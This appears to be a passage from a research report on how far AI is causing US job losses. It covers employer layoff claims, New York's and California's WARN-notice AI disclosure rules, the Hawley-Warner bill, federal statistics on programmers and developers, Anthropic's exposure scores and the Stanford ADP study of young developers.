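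Some research also supports the employers. According to 中财网, a number of studies have found no mass unemployment from AI so far, but have found that large companies that adopt AI lay off a relatively high share of their staff, and that people early in their careers are affected more. This could be because AI is displacing some workers at the companies that use it most. It could also be because large companies already planning to cut costs were quicker to buy AI, so the pattern isn't enough to settle the dispute.

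Employers also have reasons to avoid citing AI. Andy Challenger said in July that doing so can put off staff and job applicants. Customers will also notice if a company wrongly claims AI can do the work and its support gets worse or its products stop improving.

AI's role in these cuts depends on how many of the same jobs the employer would have cut without it. Block would probably have cut some jobs anyway, but far fewer than 4,000. The company had been shrinking for years and had begun another round of cuts, but nothing in its earlier behavior suggests that it was about to let 40% of its staff go. P&G has a long record of productivity programs and would surely have kept cutting costs. Much of its automation consists of robotics and warehouse equipment that it was installing anyway, so the part that depends on recent AI may be small.

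Block's explanation can therefore fairly be called "AI washing" in the sense that Dorsey's letter gave only one of several causes for the decision, but the term is too strong if it means that AI was just a pretext. It hardly applies to P&G, whose executives talked mainly about automation. The AI label on P&G's cuts seems to have come from Challenger.

### Jobs that disappear without an announcement

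Challenger's count can also err in the opposite direction, which gets less attention. It misses employers that use AI to get by with fewer people but never announce a job cut.

If a company with 10,000 employees expects to grow by 18%, as Block did, and normally hires in line with its growth, it would add 1,800 people. If AI lets the existing staff handle the extra work, the company hires nobody. There is no layoff to report and no dismissed worker to claim benefits. The company may not even think of this as a decision about AI, since its managers only asked for fewer new positions.

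Attrition also draws little notice. P&G may reach much of its target through attrition, and its plan is in the count only because the company announced it to investors. A competitor that automated its warehouses at the same speed without announcing it would add nothing to the count.

Outsourcing can hide AI's role as well. A call center that loses a customer may lay people off and give "contract loss" as the reason, even if the customer left because it had switched to AI.

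So the count can err in both directions, and the errors do not cancel out predictably because they affect different people. Announced cuts mostly affect people who already have jobs, while a hiring slowdown affects people looking for one. Payroll records of young developers may therefore show an effect that layoff announcements miss.

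## New York's layoff notice and the missing official count

New York was the first state to ask employers on an official form whether technology such as AI had contributed to a layoff. By May 2026, more than a year after the state added the question, no employer had answered yes.

Governor Kathy Hochul announced the plan in January 2025. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) presented it as an answer to secrecy about AI-related layoffs and warned that employers might not want to admit AI's role. Without needing a new law, Hochul directed the state's Department of Labor to collect the information through its existing system for WARN notices, which give advance warning of large layoffs. The department added the question in March 2025.

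### What New York asks, and of whom

The department uses a checkbox to ask employers whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). An employer that checks the box must name the technology. The choices include AI and robotic processes, according to the lawyers Gutstein and Uddin (2025). Checking the box does not require the employer to give workers more notice, pay or retraining.

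New York's WARN law applies to private employers with at least 50 full-time employees in the state and requires 90 days' notice, compared with 60 under federal law. An employer must file a notice if it closes a site or unit and at least 25 full-time employees lose their jobs. It must also file one if it lays off at least 25 full-time employees who make up at least a third of a site's full-time staff, or at least 250 regardless of their share. According to the law firm Proskauer, moving an operation 50 miles or more can also require a notice.

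Someone with authority to bind the employer must sign the notice and attest that everything in it is true, according to Littler's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*. But the legislature never wrote the question into the WARN statute, so the statute has no penalty aimed at a false answer. Knowingly filing a false document with a state agency is a crime in New York, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the employer knew technology had contributed to the layoffs, and when Gutstein and Uddin wrote, the department had not defined "artificial intelligence" for the form. It is also unclear whether employers have to answer. Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory, but according to the National Law Review, employers could reasonably wonder whether it is optional.

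### More than 750 notices and no yes

In almost a year, New York received more than 750 layoff notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 workers, and no employer gave AI as a reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* The National Law Review also reported in May 2026 that no employer had cited AI or automation. On December 3, Giella (2026) repeated the one-year finding in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* but gave no newer total.

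Any company that publicly linked its job cuts to AI and filed a New York notice for them in that period therefore left AI off the form. Block may be one such company. If enough of the people it dismissed in early 2026 worked at one New York site, it had to file a notice, and in that case it did not check the AI box. But it may have cut too few jobs there to have to file.

Challenger's count of about 62,000 AI-cited cuts from July 2025 through January 2026 gives a rough idea of the gap. New York has about 6% of US jobs, so its proportional share would be around 3,700, equal to 13% of the workers covered by the state's notices. Many of those cuts would not have required a notice, because announced cuts include vacant posts and attrition. But employers probably should have answered yes for some of them.

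### Why employers might not check the box

AI probably had nothing to do with most of the layoffs in these notices. Employers gave reasons such as bankruptcy, the end of a contract, the sale of the business or a relocation, and there is no reason to doubt most of them.

If all 162 employers answered honestly and technology had contributed to layoffs at 1% of such employers, a count of zero would still occur by chance about one time in five. At 5%, it would occur about one time in 4,000. If the answers were honest, a count of zero therefore suggests a true rate below about 2%. That is believable for AI alone in 2025, when Challenger attributed 4.5% of announced cuts to AI and a few large employers accounted for many of those. It is harder to believe for technology of every kind, which New York asks about, because warehouse robots and self-service software were replacing some workers long before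 current AI systems.

The dates also explain part of the gap between New York's count and Challenger's 2026 figures. About 60% of the 121,401 AI-cited cuts that Challenger recorded through October came after the end of April, too late to have much effect on a count reported in mid-May.

The size thresholds keep some layoffs out of the state's count, but they don't explain why none of the employers that filed checked the box.

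The question is broad, since technology only has to have "contributed", but employers may read it more narrowly. The National Law Review suggests that some may think it applies only when AI was the sole reason, or may decide that their software doesn't count as "technological innovation or automation". An employer that cuts staff to pay for AI, or because it expects AI to do the work next year, could also answer no in good faith.

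Legal risk probably matters too. Securities law punishes misleading statements to investors, but an executive can make vague predictions about what AI makes possible that are hard to prove false. On the New York form, the signer attests to a fact about a particular layoff. A company faces almost no consequences for leaving the box empty, but checking it gives unions, reporters and the dismissed workers' lawyers a document to cite.

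The most likely explanation is that most of the 162 employers had nothing to report, and that the few with a mixed case left the box empty because it was easier. If so, the zero is weak evidence that AI was eliminating no jobs in New York. It is also weak evidence of AI washing, since employers who sincerely blamed AI in public had the same reasons to leave the box empty. Without clear guidance, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox," according to Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed.

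### State laws after New York's

Connecticut and California have gone further and written the question into law. Giella reports that Connecticut's law, in force since October 2026, requires employers to say in their WARN notices whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. It applies when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating positions. The employer's notice must list the job functions the technology will take over, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). The state must publish a summary of these layoffs every quarter and, by January 2028, report to the legislature on AI's effect on hiring. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law does not change the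 existing size thresholds or penalties, so California will miss small layoffs, as New York does. Existing law allows a fine of up to $500 a day for failing to give the required notice.

Earlier drafts would also have required employers to tell the state when they stopped hiring because of AI. Legislators dropped that requirement, which might have helped count the jobs that disappear without a layoff.

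New York's legislature has tried to fill the same gap. In June 2026 it passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on AI's effects on their workforce, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). They would report how many workers they had displaced because of AI, how many hours they had cut or added, how many jobs AI had created, and how many positions they had chosen not to refill, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The law firm Thompson Coburn says a business that missed the March 1 deadline could be fined up to $500 a day, though the state could waive or reduce the fine if the business filed within 90 days of a warning. Lawmakers were still pressing Hochul to act on the bill in early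 September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). Giella did not include it among the state laws in force in December.

### The Hawley-Warner bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the main proposal for a national count in November 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), listed companies and federal agencies would report to the Department of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would give four numbers for their US workforce:

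- people laid off
- people hired
- positions that were occupied in the previous quarter and that the employer has decided not to refill
- people in retraining

Each number covers only changes "substantially due to" AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish the results within 60 days of each quarter's end, and the department would analyze the net effect every second quarter. The Secretary of Labor would have 180 days after enactment to decide which private companies must also report. The bill has no penalty for a late or false report.

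The definitions leave out some of what employers mean when they cite AI. A layoff counts only if AI replaces or automates the functions of the people dismissed, so a company that cuts its recruiters to pay for computing power would report nothing. The third number would include a programmer who quits and isn't replaced, but not jobs that a growing company never creates because of AI.

The bill has not become law. *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site PolicySoup, shows it still in the Senate committee that handles labor. Representatives Steven Horsford, Sara Jacobs and James Moylan introduced a House version, H.R. 9352 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, 2026), in June 2026. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

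Other members of Congress want to avoid a new reporting system. *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce AI Workforce Impact Study Act* (2026), from Congresswoman Valerie Foushee's office, describes a bill that would have the Government Accountability Office, which does research for Congress, study AI's effect on the workforce since 2022. Congressional staff have also urged the Labor Department and the Census Bureau to add AI questions to their existing surveys, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). The Hawley-Warner bill would also let employers report through a revised federal survey.

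### A layoff with three causes

All of these rules depend on deciding whether AI caused a layoff. An invented company has 100 customer support workers, who each handle 1,000 requests a month. Three things happen in the same quarter:

- A large client leaves and takes 20% of the requests with it, which leaves 80,000 a month.
- The company installs an AI system that resolves a quarter of the remaining requests, which leaves 60,000.
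- To save money, managers raise each worker's target to 1,250 requests a month and accept worse service.

The company now needs 48 support workers, so it dismisses 52.

If AI had been the only change, the company would have needed 75 workers and dismissed 25. If the client had left and the target had gone up without AI, it would have needed 64. On that comparison, AI accounts for only the last 16 dismissals. Both 25 and 16 are correct answers to reasonable questions. Because the dismissed workers all did the same work, no one can identify which 16 or 25 of them lost their jobs to AI.

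California's legislators revised the bill's standard for AI-caused layoffs more than once. An early draft covered job losses caused "in whole or primarily" by AI or other automation, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. By June 2026 the draft covered only layoffs "caused in whole" by such technology, according to an attorney analysis from Thomson Reuters (2026). The final law covers those caused "in whole or in substantial part".

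| Rule | Dismissals that count as AI-related |
|---|---|
| New York's form: technology "contributed" | A yes on a notice covering all 52 |
| California's early draft: "in whole or primarily" | 52 if "primarily" means the largest cause, 0 if it means more than half |
| California's June draft: "caused in whole" | 0 |
| California's final law: "in whole or in substantial part" | Probably 52 |
| Hawley-Warner bill: people laid off "substantially due to" AI | 0, 16, 25 or 52, depending on how the department reads "substantially" |
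| Challenger: one reason for each cut | 0 to 52, depending on how the firm divides them |

A legislature therefore has to choose how much AI must contribute for a layoff to count, and whether the employer reports a yes for the whole layoff or a number of people. If it wants a number, it also has to say what the employer should compare the layoff with. The most useful comparison is probably the one that gives 16, because it counts the workers who would have kept their jobs if the company had not installed the AI system and everything else had gone ahead. But that number is the employer's estimate, and an outsider can check it only with access to the company's internal plans.

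### The arguments for and against mandatory reporting

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that voluntary statements leave out too much. In his office's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), Senator Mark Warner says that "good policy starts with good data" and that the reports would also show where AI was creating jobs. Even with errors, quarterly figures that used the same definition could show a trend, as long as employers didn't change how they answered.

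The cost to governments looks modest. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 951* (2026) estimates that an earlier, broader version of the bill would cost $1.8 million at the start and at least $400,000 a year. Employers would bear more of the burden, since a careful answer means redoing something like the support-center calculation for every reduction in staff, and a large company with hundreds of teams would be tempted to guess.

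A more serious problem is that employers can avoid reporting AI's role by calling a cut a restructuring or splitting it into batches too small to require a notice. Their incentive to do this grows with the consequences of reporting AI as a cause. Another New York proposal, the automation displacement protection act, would give workers displaced by AI 90 days of continued employment, equivalent wages or retraining, and would fine employers up to $10,000 a day for willful violations, according to the National Law Review. That might help the workers who qualify, but it would also give employers a strong reason to cite another cause, which would make the count less accurate.

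*How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. The National Law Review reports that a commentator named Frazier suggested New York work with AI labs instead of relying mainly on employers' own reports. The labs could quickly show which tasks their customers use AI for, but they don't know whom those customers dismiss or decide not to hire.

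A confidential survey would remove much of the incentive to hide AI's role, but it would not make the cause of a layoff easier to identify. The survey would be more useful if it asked employers for facts they already have, such as when they started using an AI system, which tasks it took over, and how many people did the work before and after. Researchers could then compare those employers with similar ones that had not adopted AI.

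## Computer programmers and software developers in federal statistics

Nobody has counted how many US programmers have lost their jobs to AI. Federal surveys can still show whether the occupation is shrinking, when the decline began, and whether programmers are struggling to find work.

The latest annual figures are for 2025, so they are too old to reflect any of the AI-cited cuts that employers announced in 2026.

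### Two occupations that overlap

In federal statistics, a computer programmer writes, changes and tests code, usually from someone else's specifications. A software developer works out what users need and designs software to provide it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* describes developers as drawing diagrams that show programmers what code to write, but adds that some developers write code themselves.

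Most software developers probably write code. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Crane and Soto, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, looked at how developers describe their duties and concluded that modern developers spend much of their time coding. The official category of "computer programmer" therefore covers only a small part of the people who write code for a living.

In the table below, the employer counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). The household figures come from its *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*.

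| | Computer programmers | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, according to employers (May 2025) | 92,230 | 1,687,890 |
| Employed people, according to households (2025) | about 381,000 | about 2,254,000 |
| Median annual pay (May 2025) | $100,390 | $135,980 |
| Unemployment rate (2025) | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Projected change in jobs, 2025 to 2035 | down 7% | up 10% |

The counts of programmers and developers can change even when nobody is hired or dismissed. Suppose a bank employs 100 programmers and retitles 40 of them "software engineer" without changing their work. If the bank then reports them as developers, the employer survey will show 40 fewer programmers and 40 more developers. Job titles don't reliably distinguish the two occupations either. O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers*, a page in a federally sponsored occupational database, lists "Java Developer" among the titles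 that programmers report.

Some of the movement reflects real changes in the job, as programmers take on design work or developers take over the coding. Either way, the number of programmers can fall substantially while the number of people paid to write code holds steady or grows.

### How two surveys reach such different totals

The household survey shows about four times as many programmers as the employer survey. Unlike the employer survey, it includes self-employed people, but they make up only about 6% of programmers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*. Most of the gap probably comes from people classifying the same jobs differently. A company may report an employee as a software developer while she tells the household survey's interviewer that she is a programmer.

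The household survey covers about 60,000 households a month, and the results normally come out within weeks. Those households contain roughly 70,000 workers, so even if every household answered, the sample would include only about 160 programmers, three or four of them unemployed. Annual averages are steadier, but many of the same people appear in several months. A year-to-year change of a few percent in the number of programmers may be noise, and the unemployment rate of 2.2% is only a rough guide.

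The employer survey is far larger but much slower to show changes. It samples about 1.1 million workplaces, of which about two-thirds respond, and the bureau fills in the rest with data from similar workplaces. The bureau collects the sample in six batches over three years, so the May 2025 estimates, published in May 2026, include answers from as far back as November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. A sudden fall in programming jobs would take three years to show up in full because each annual estimate replaces only a third of the sample.

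The bureau bases its ten-year projections on existing employment data, mainly the employer survey, rather than on a separate sample, so the projections share that survey's delays and its way of classifying jobs.

### Most of the decline came before capable coding models

Programmer employment peaked above 700,000 during the dot-com boom and by early 2025 had fallen to its lowest since 1980, according to *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted to its lowest* (Rogelberg, 2025). The table combines annual household figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* with the starting points of several past projections.

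| Year | Full-time programmers, household survey | Programmer jobs, projections program |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 689,000 | |
| 2003 | 492,000 | |
| 2010 | 429,000 | |
| 2016 | 403,000 | 294,900 |
| 2019 | 425,000 | |
| 2021 | 387,000 | |
| 2022 | 422,000 | |
| 2023 | 375,000 | 139,400 |
| 2024 | 325,000 | 121,200 |
| 2025 | 352,000 | |

In the household survey, the number of full-time programmers fell by 337,000 between 2000 and 2025. More than half of that decline had happened by 2003, after the dot-com crash, and nearly four-fifths by 2022. AI coding assistants existed shortly before ChatGPT but could do much less than later models, so AI can explain at most about a fifth of the decline.

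The number of programmers was almost the same in 2022 as in 2010, then fell 23% in two years. That drop is probably too large to be noise. Its timing fits AI, but it also fits the end of the pandemic hiring boom, because programmer employment had jumped 9% in 2022. The decline to 2025 is 17% measured from 2022, but 9% measured from 2021. Employment recovered slightly in 2025, when coding models were better than ever. That doesn't fit a simple story of AI replacing programmers, though the recovery may be noise.

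The projections program's figures fell much faster, by 53% between 2016 and 2023, while households reported only 7% fewer full-time programmers. If half of all programming jobs had disappeared, the household survey should have shown a much larger loss. More likely, employers increasingly classified people who write code as developers. The growing developer category could easily have absorbed them, since the entire drop of 173,700 programmer jobs from 2016 to 2024 equals about a tenth of today's developers.

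### Slower growth across all coding jobs

One way around the problem of job titles is to count everyone whose work involves a lot of programming. Crane and Soto did this with monthly household data for ten occupations, which together made up about 3.7% of US employment in 2022. Software developers are the largest of the ten, and programmers are about 8% of the group.

Employment in these occupations grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release, nearly four times as fast as private employment overall, and has grown by about 1% a year since. In industries where more than a tenth of workers are coders, growth fell from about 6% a year to roughly zero. Excluding the pandemic months, or all of 2022 and 2023, does not eliminate the slowdown.

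Software developers made up about 1.4% of employed people in both 2022 and 2025, while programmers' share fell from 0.29% to 0.23%.

The slowdown could have happened because the industries that employ coders were doing badly for other reasons. To check, the economists calculated how coder employment would have changed if coders had remained a constant share of the workforce in each industry. Actual employment fell behind that estimate after ChatGPT's release. After adjusting for industry trends in this way, coder employment grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it had before the release.

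The group had nearly 6 million workers in 2022, so three years of growth at 3 percentage points below the earlier pace would leave roughly half a million fewer coding jobs than the old trend implied. This is the closest the federal data come to a number for AI's effect on coders, but it is an upper-end guess at best. Employers never created most of those jobs, so the figure doesn't mean that half a million people were dismissed. AI may also be responsible for only part of the shortfall. If companies hired too many coders in 2021 relative to their other staff, correcting that mistake would have produced the same pattern.

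### The federal projections for 2025 to 2035

International Business Times reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a 7% fall in the number of computer programmers between 2025 and 2035, and gives automation, including AI, as one of the reasons. With around 100,000 programmers in the employer data, that would be a loss of about 7,000 jobs. The bureau expects the number of software developers to grow from 1,717,800 to 1,892,600, a gain of 174,700. It expects AI, robotics, connected devices and computer security to create demand for software.

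In the previous year's edition, the bureau gave two reasons for the programmers' decline. Companies would automate repetitive coding, which leaves less work for people, and developers would take over some of the more skilled programming, which moves work between occupations without reducing it.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics first projects the labor force, then the economy as a whole, then output and employment in each industry, and finally the occupations each industry will need. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) assumes that the economy will be at full employment in 2035 and that technology will advance at about its historical pace. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the method would show higher output and no change in employment. Because the method assumes full employment, its results can't be used as evidence that AI won't cause mass unemployment.

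Bureau of Labor Statistics staff can adjust employment projections for particular occupations, but only when they have convincing evidence, according to the bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. Their research for this edition covered language models and AI agents. The bureau warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it did in the past, a warning that is especially relevant to coding.

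Earlier projections correctly predicted a decline in programmer jobs but badly misjudged its size. The 2016 edition of the handbook page *Computer Programmers* projected a 7% decline over ten years, the same as today's projection. The figures for the 2023 edition come from O*NET OnLine's *Wisconsin Employment Trends*, which also gives national totals.

| Projection | Jobs at the start | Jobs projected at the end | What happened |
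|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2026 | 294,900 | 273,600 | 121,200 by 2024 |
| 2023 to 2033 | 139,400 | 126,000 | 121,200 by 2024 |
| 2024 to 2034 | 121,200 | 113,900 | about 98,000 in 2025 |

The last figure is an estimate that adds 6% self-employed workers to the 2025 employer count. By this estimate, the number of programmers fell below the two most recent ten-year projections within a year. Retitling probably explains much of the error, since the bureau has to project which job titles employers will use as well as how many workers they will need.

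The outlook for developers has also weakened. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now projects growth of 10%, down from the 17.9% it projected two years earlier for 2023 to 2033. The new rate is still nearly three times the average for all occupations.

### How Anthropic measures exposure to AI

Unlike the projections, which start from past employment, *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) starts from what people use AI to do. It ranks computer programmers first among all US occupations on its measure of "observed exposure", with a score of about 75%. Massenkoff and McCrory both work for Anthropic, which sells the Claude models whose usage they measured.

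The calculation starts with O*NET's lists of tasks for about 800 occupations. A task counts toward the score only if an earlier study judged that a language model, alone or with additional software, could at least double the speed of the work. The task must also appear often enough in work-related use of Claude. Tasks that people hand over to Claude entirely get full weight, and tasks they do with Claude get half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

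Suppose a programmer spends 60% of her time on routine code, 30% on finding bugs and 10% in meetings. If people hand routine code over to Claude entirely, work with it to find bugs, and don't use it for meetings, her occupation would score 60% plus half of 30%, or 75%.

Programmers rank first largely because the federal definition of their job is narrow. Nearly all their listed tasks involve writing, updating or testing code, which is what people use Claude for most. The broader group of computer and mathematical occupations scores only 33%, although language models could in theory speed up 94% of its tasks. Customer service representatives rank second, and data entry workers score 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, score zero.

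The official task list for developers describes them as mostly designing software and meeting clients. If they write a lot of code, as Crane and Soto argue, a score based on that list will probably be too low.

Anthropic's commercial interest could bias the work either way, because a high score makes its product look useful and a finding that few people have lost their jobs makes it look harmless. A more concrete problem is that the usage data come from one company whose customers include many coders. More than a third of Claude queries in an early release of the data were about computer and mathematical work, nearly all of it programming. In a separate study of ChatGPT, programming accounted for only 4.2% of prompts.

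The high ranking is more reliable than the exact score. Crane and Soto found that more than 98% of coders work in occupations in the most exposed fifth, both in the Claude data and in an older measure based on judgments of what AI could do. The two measures gave different results for roughly half of the other highly exposed jobs.

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing its own exposure ratings, which sort occupations into four levels. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five sources, including a Microsoft measure based on its Copilot assistant and Anthropic's scores, so it isn't an independent check on Anthropic's scores.

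### What Anthropic found on unemployment and hiring

Anthropic used the federal household survey, which records unemployed people's last jobs, to see whether workers exposed to AI were losing their jobs. It compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among the 30% whose exposure score was zero. The gap has hardly changed since ChatGPT came out, and the small rise among exposed workers is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

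The comparison could detect a relative rise of about 1 percentage point, so it would have picked up a recession among office workers that doubled their unemployment rate from 3% to 6%. But it can't show much about programmers alone, who make up less than 1% of the exposed group. If every programmer had become unemployed, the group's rate would have risen by only about 0.9 points.

The household survey's separate unemployment rate for programmers was 2.2% in 2025, about half the national rate of 4.3%. That is mildly reassuring, but it leaves out former programmers who took other kinds of work or stopped looking, and graduates who never found a first programming job. The rates for people who do similar work are worrying, at 10.6% for web developers and 7.1% for software testers, although each is based on very few respondents.

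Anthropic found more sign of an effect on young people's hiring. It tracked survey respondents aged 22 to 25 monthly and counted how many started new jobs. About 2% a month started jobs in occupations with no exposure to AI, and that rate was stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and its average since ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022. Workers older than 25 had no such decline.

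The 14% result only just reaches statistical significance, and it covers customer service, data entry and other work exposed to AI as well as coding. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found different work or gone back to school, and surveys often record job changes inaccurately. The result would be weak evidence alone, but it agrees with payroll records that show falling employment among young developers.

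### Why 75% of tasks does not mean 75% of jobs

A task counts toward the 75% score once enough people use Claude for it, even if most employers still have people do it without AI. The score therefore doesn't mean that AI already does three-quarters of programmers' work. It also doesn't measure how much time an employer saves after someone has checked the result.

Even where AI is in full use, its effect on jobs depends on how much more software customers want. Suppose a team of 100 programmers uses AI to double its speed on 75% of its work. The same output now takes 62.5% of the time, so the employer could manage with about 63 people. But software has also become cheaper to make, so customers may want more of it. If they want 30% more, the employer needs 81 programmers. If they want 60% more, it needs 100, and if they want twice as much, it needs 125.

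Demand for software has grown that strongly before. TPRI (2026), a technology policy research group at Boston University, argues that better tools have made software cheaper and better and led to new products, which raised total employment of developers. Crane and Soto think this is more likely in the long run than the short run, because businesses need time to develop new products. Job growth also depends on the extra work requiring people, and a model that can write existing software may be able to write the additional software too.

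If AI can't settle an unclear specification or take responsibility for a release, the employer may still need a programmer, however fast the other tasks become. Anthropic cites a theory from the economists Gans and Goldfarb that employment may change only once AI has reached all the tasks in a job. But in a large team, the employer can often give the remaining tasks to fewer people.

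## Developers aged 22 to 25 in payroll records

The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 at a large, fixed set of US companies fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and September 2025, while the number of older developers grew. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using monthly payroll records that show how many people of each age hold each job.

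The three economists work at Stanford University. They first issued the paper in August 2025 and revised it that November and in August 2026. They think young workers may be an early sign of how AI will affect others, like the canaries miners once carried because the birds reacted to gas before people did. They describe a pattern and don't claim to prove that AI caused it.

### The payroll records

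ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States, handles pay for companies that together employ more than 26 million workers. The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) includes only companies with ADP records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and only their full-time workers under 70. That leaves 3.5 to 5 million people a month. Because the set of companies is fixed, a company that switches to another payroll provider doesn't look like a mass layoff. But the sample leaves out every company founded since 2021, including AI start-ups that may be hiring.

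The main advantage of these records is their size. The federal household survey includes only 23 to 48 developers aged 22 to 25 each month, too few to measure a 20% fall reliably. The ADP sample has 250,000 to 350,000 workers of that age across all occupations.

ADP has job titles for only about 70% of workers. The 2026 version fills many of the gaps with the same person's earlier or later title. With the gaps filled, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 12% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, compared with 8% lower without this step.

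The main measure of AI exposure comes from an earlier team, which used GPT-4 to rate how susceptible each task in the O*NET database is to language models. The most exposed fifth of occupations includes computer programmers and software developers, but also accountants, receptionists and customer service representatives. The least exposed fifth includes dishwashers, plumbers and home health aides. A second measure uses Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do.

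ADP supplies the data and helps fund the Stanford lab that runs the project. Outsiders can't get the underlying records to check the work, although the lab publishes results by occupation every month.

### When the fall among young developers began

The authors measured the 20% fall from a peak in late 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's release. International Business Times reported in November 2026 that the fall had happened since 2024, which contradicts the paper. The mistake may come from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update of the findings. According to the dashboard, when the authors adjusted for as many other factors as they could, the declines in exposed occupations became statistically significant only in 2024.

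The fall began about a year before the 2024 improvement in coding models, which matters for judging AI's role. Models solved 4.4% of the problems on SWE-bench, a widely used test, in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024. When the fall began, they could do little of a developer's job.

In the November 2025 version, employment was still growing for developers in every older age group. By July 2026 the dashboard showed large declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups, and growth for everyone else. The losses may be spreading to developers in their late twenties and early thirties, though the change is small so far.

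Customer service representatives, whose work is also highly exposed to AI, follow nearly the same pattern. Among home health aides, whose work is mostly physical and personal, employment has grown fastest in the youngest group.

### What the 19% figure compares

The main figure in the August 2026 version is for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations, not for developers specifically. Their employment in June 2026 was 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast since November 2022 as employment of the same age group in other occupations.

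Young people's employment fell about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones. If each group had started with 100 jobs, the exposed group would have ended with 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 in the less exposed group. About half of that gap comes from growth in less exposed jobs such as nursing assistant and stock clerk.

The comparison could overstate the number of jobs lost, because some young people who would have taken exposed jobs may have taken less exposed ones instead. Suppose each group starts with 100 jobs and five people make that switch. The exposed group then has 95 jobs and the less exposed group has 105, a gap of almost 10%, although exposed employment has fallen only 5% and nobody is out of work.

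Experienced workers have no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%. Employment across the whole sample rose about 6%. It still rose about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the total.

The current figure of 19% can't be compared directly with the 13% and 16% in the August and November 2025 versions, which were calculated differently. By the current measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025.

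### Comparing workers within the same company

A company may stop hiring for reasons unrelated to AI, such as expensive loans or a lost contract. If such companies employ many young people in jobs exposed to AI, AI will look responsible in the totals. The earlier calculation removes this distortion by comparing exposed and less exposed workers of the same age at the same company in the same month.

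The table shows how much difference this can make, using only the workers aged 22 to 25 at two invented companies. One is a software company that shrinks because its loans have become expensive, and the other is a hospital chain that grows because it has more patients.

| | Exposed jobs, before and after | Less exposed jobs, before and after | Shortfall in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | 200 to 144 | 50 to 40 | 10% |
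| Hospital chain | 50 to 54 | 200 to 240 | 10% |
| Both together | 250 to 198 | 250 to 280 | 29% |

At the software company, less exposed jobs fell by 20%. If exposed jobs had fallen at the same rate, 160 would remain. The actual number, 144, is 10% lower. At the hospital chain, less exposed jobs grew by 20%. The same growth would have produced 60 exposed jobs, and the actual number, 54, is also 10% lower. Combining the companies before comparing gives a shortfall of 29%, but nearly two-thirds of that arises because most of the exposed workers were at the shrinking company.

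The paper uses a regression to make this comparison across many companies at once. The regression includes a term for each company in each month, which accounts for anything that raises or lowers hiring throughout the company. Other terms account for each company's usual mix of jobs.

The method can't remove the effect of a shock that hits only the exposed jobs within a company. If the software company hired too many junior programmers in 2021 and then stopped hiring them, but kept hiring cleaners as usual, the regression would show the same kind of gap that AI would cause.

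The within-company estimates have become weaker. In the August 2026 version, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 7% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and about 11% in the next fifth, both relative to the least exposed fifth. These estimates include smaller companies that earlier versions left out. Under the first version's stricter rules, the new estimate for the most exposed fifth is about 5%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). An appendix gives the original estimate for that group as about 11%, slightly below the headline figure of 13% at the time.

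The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up much better, at about 12% under the same rules. This counts against the AI explanation, because if exposure to AI caused the gap, it should be largest in the most exposed occupations, which include software development.

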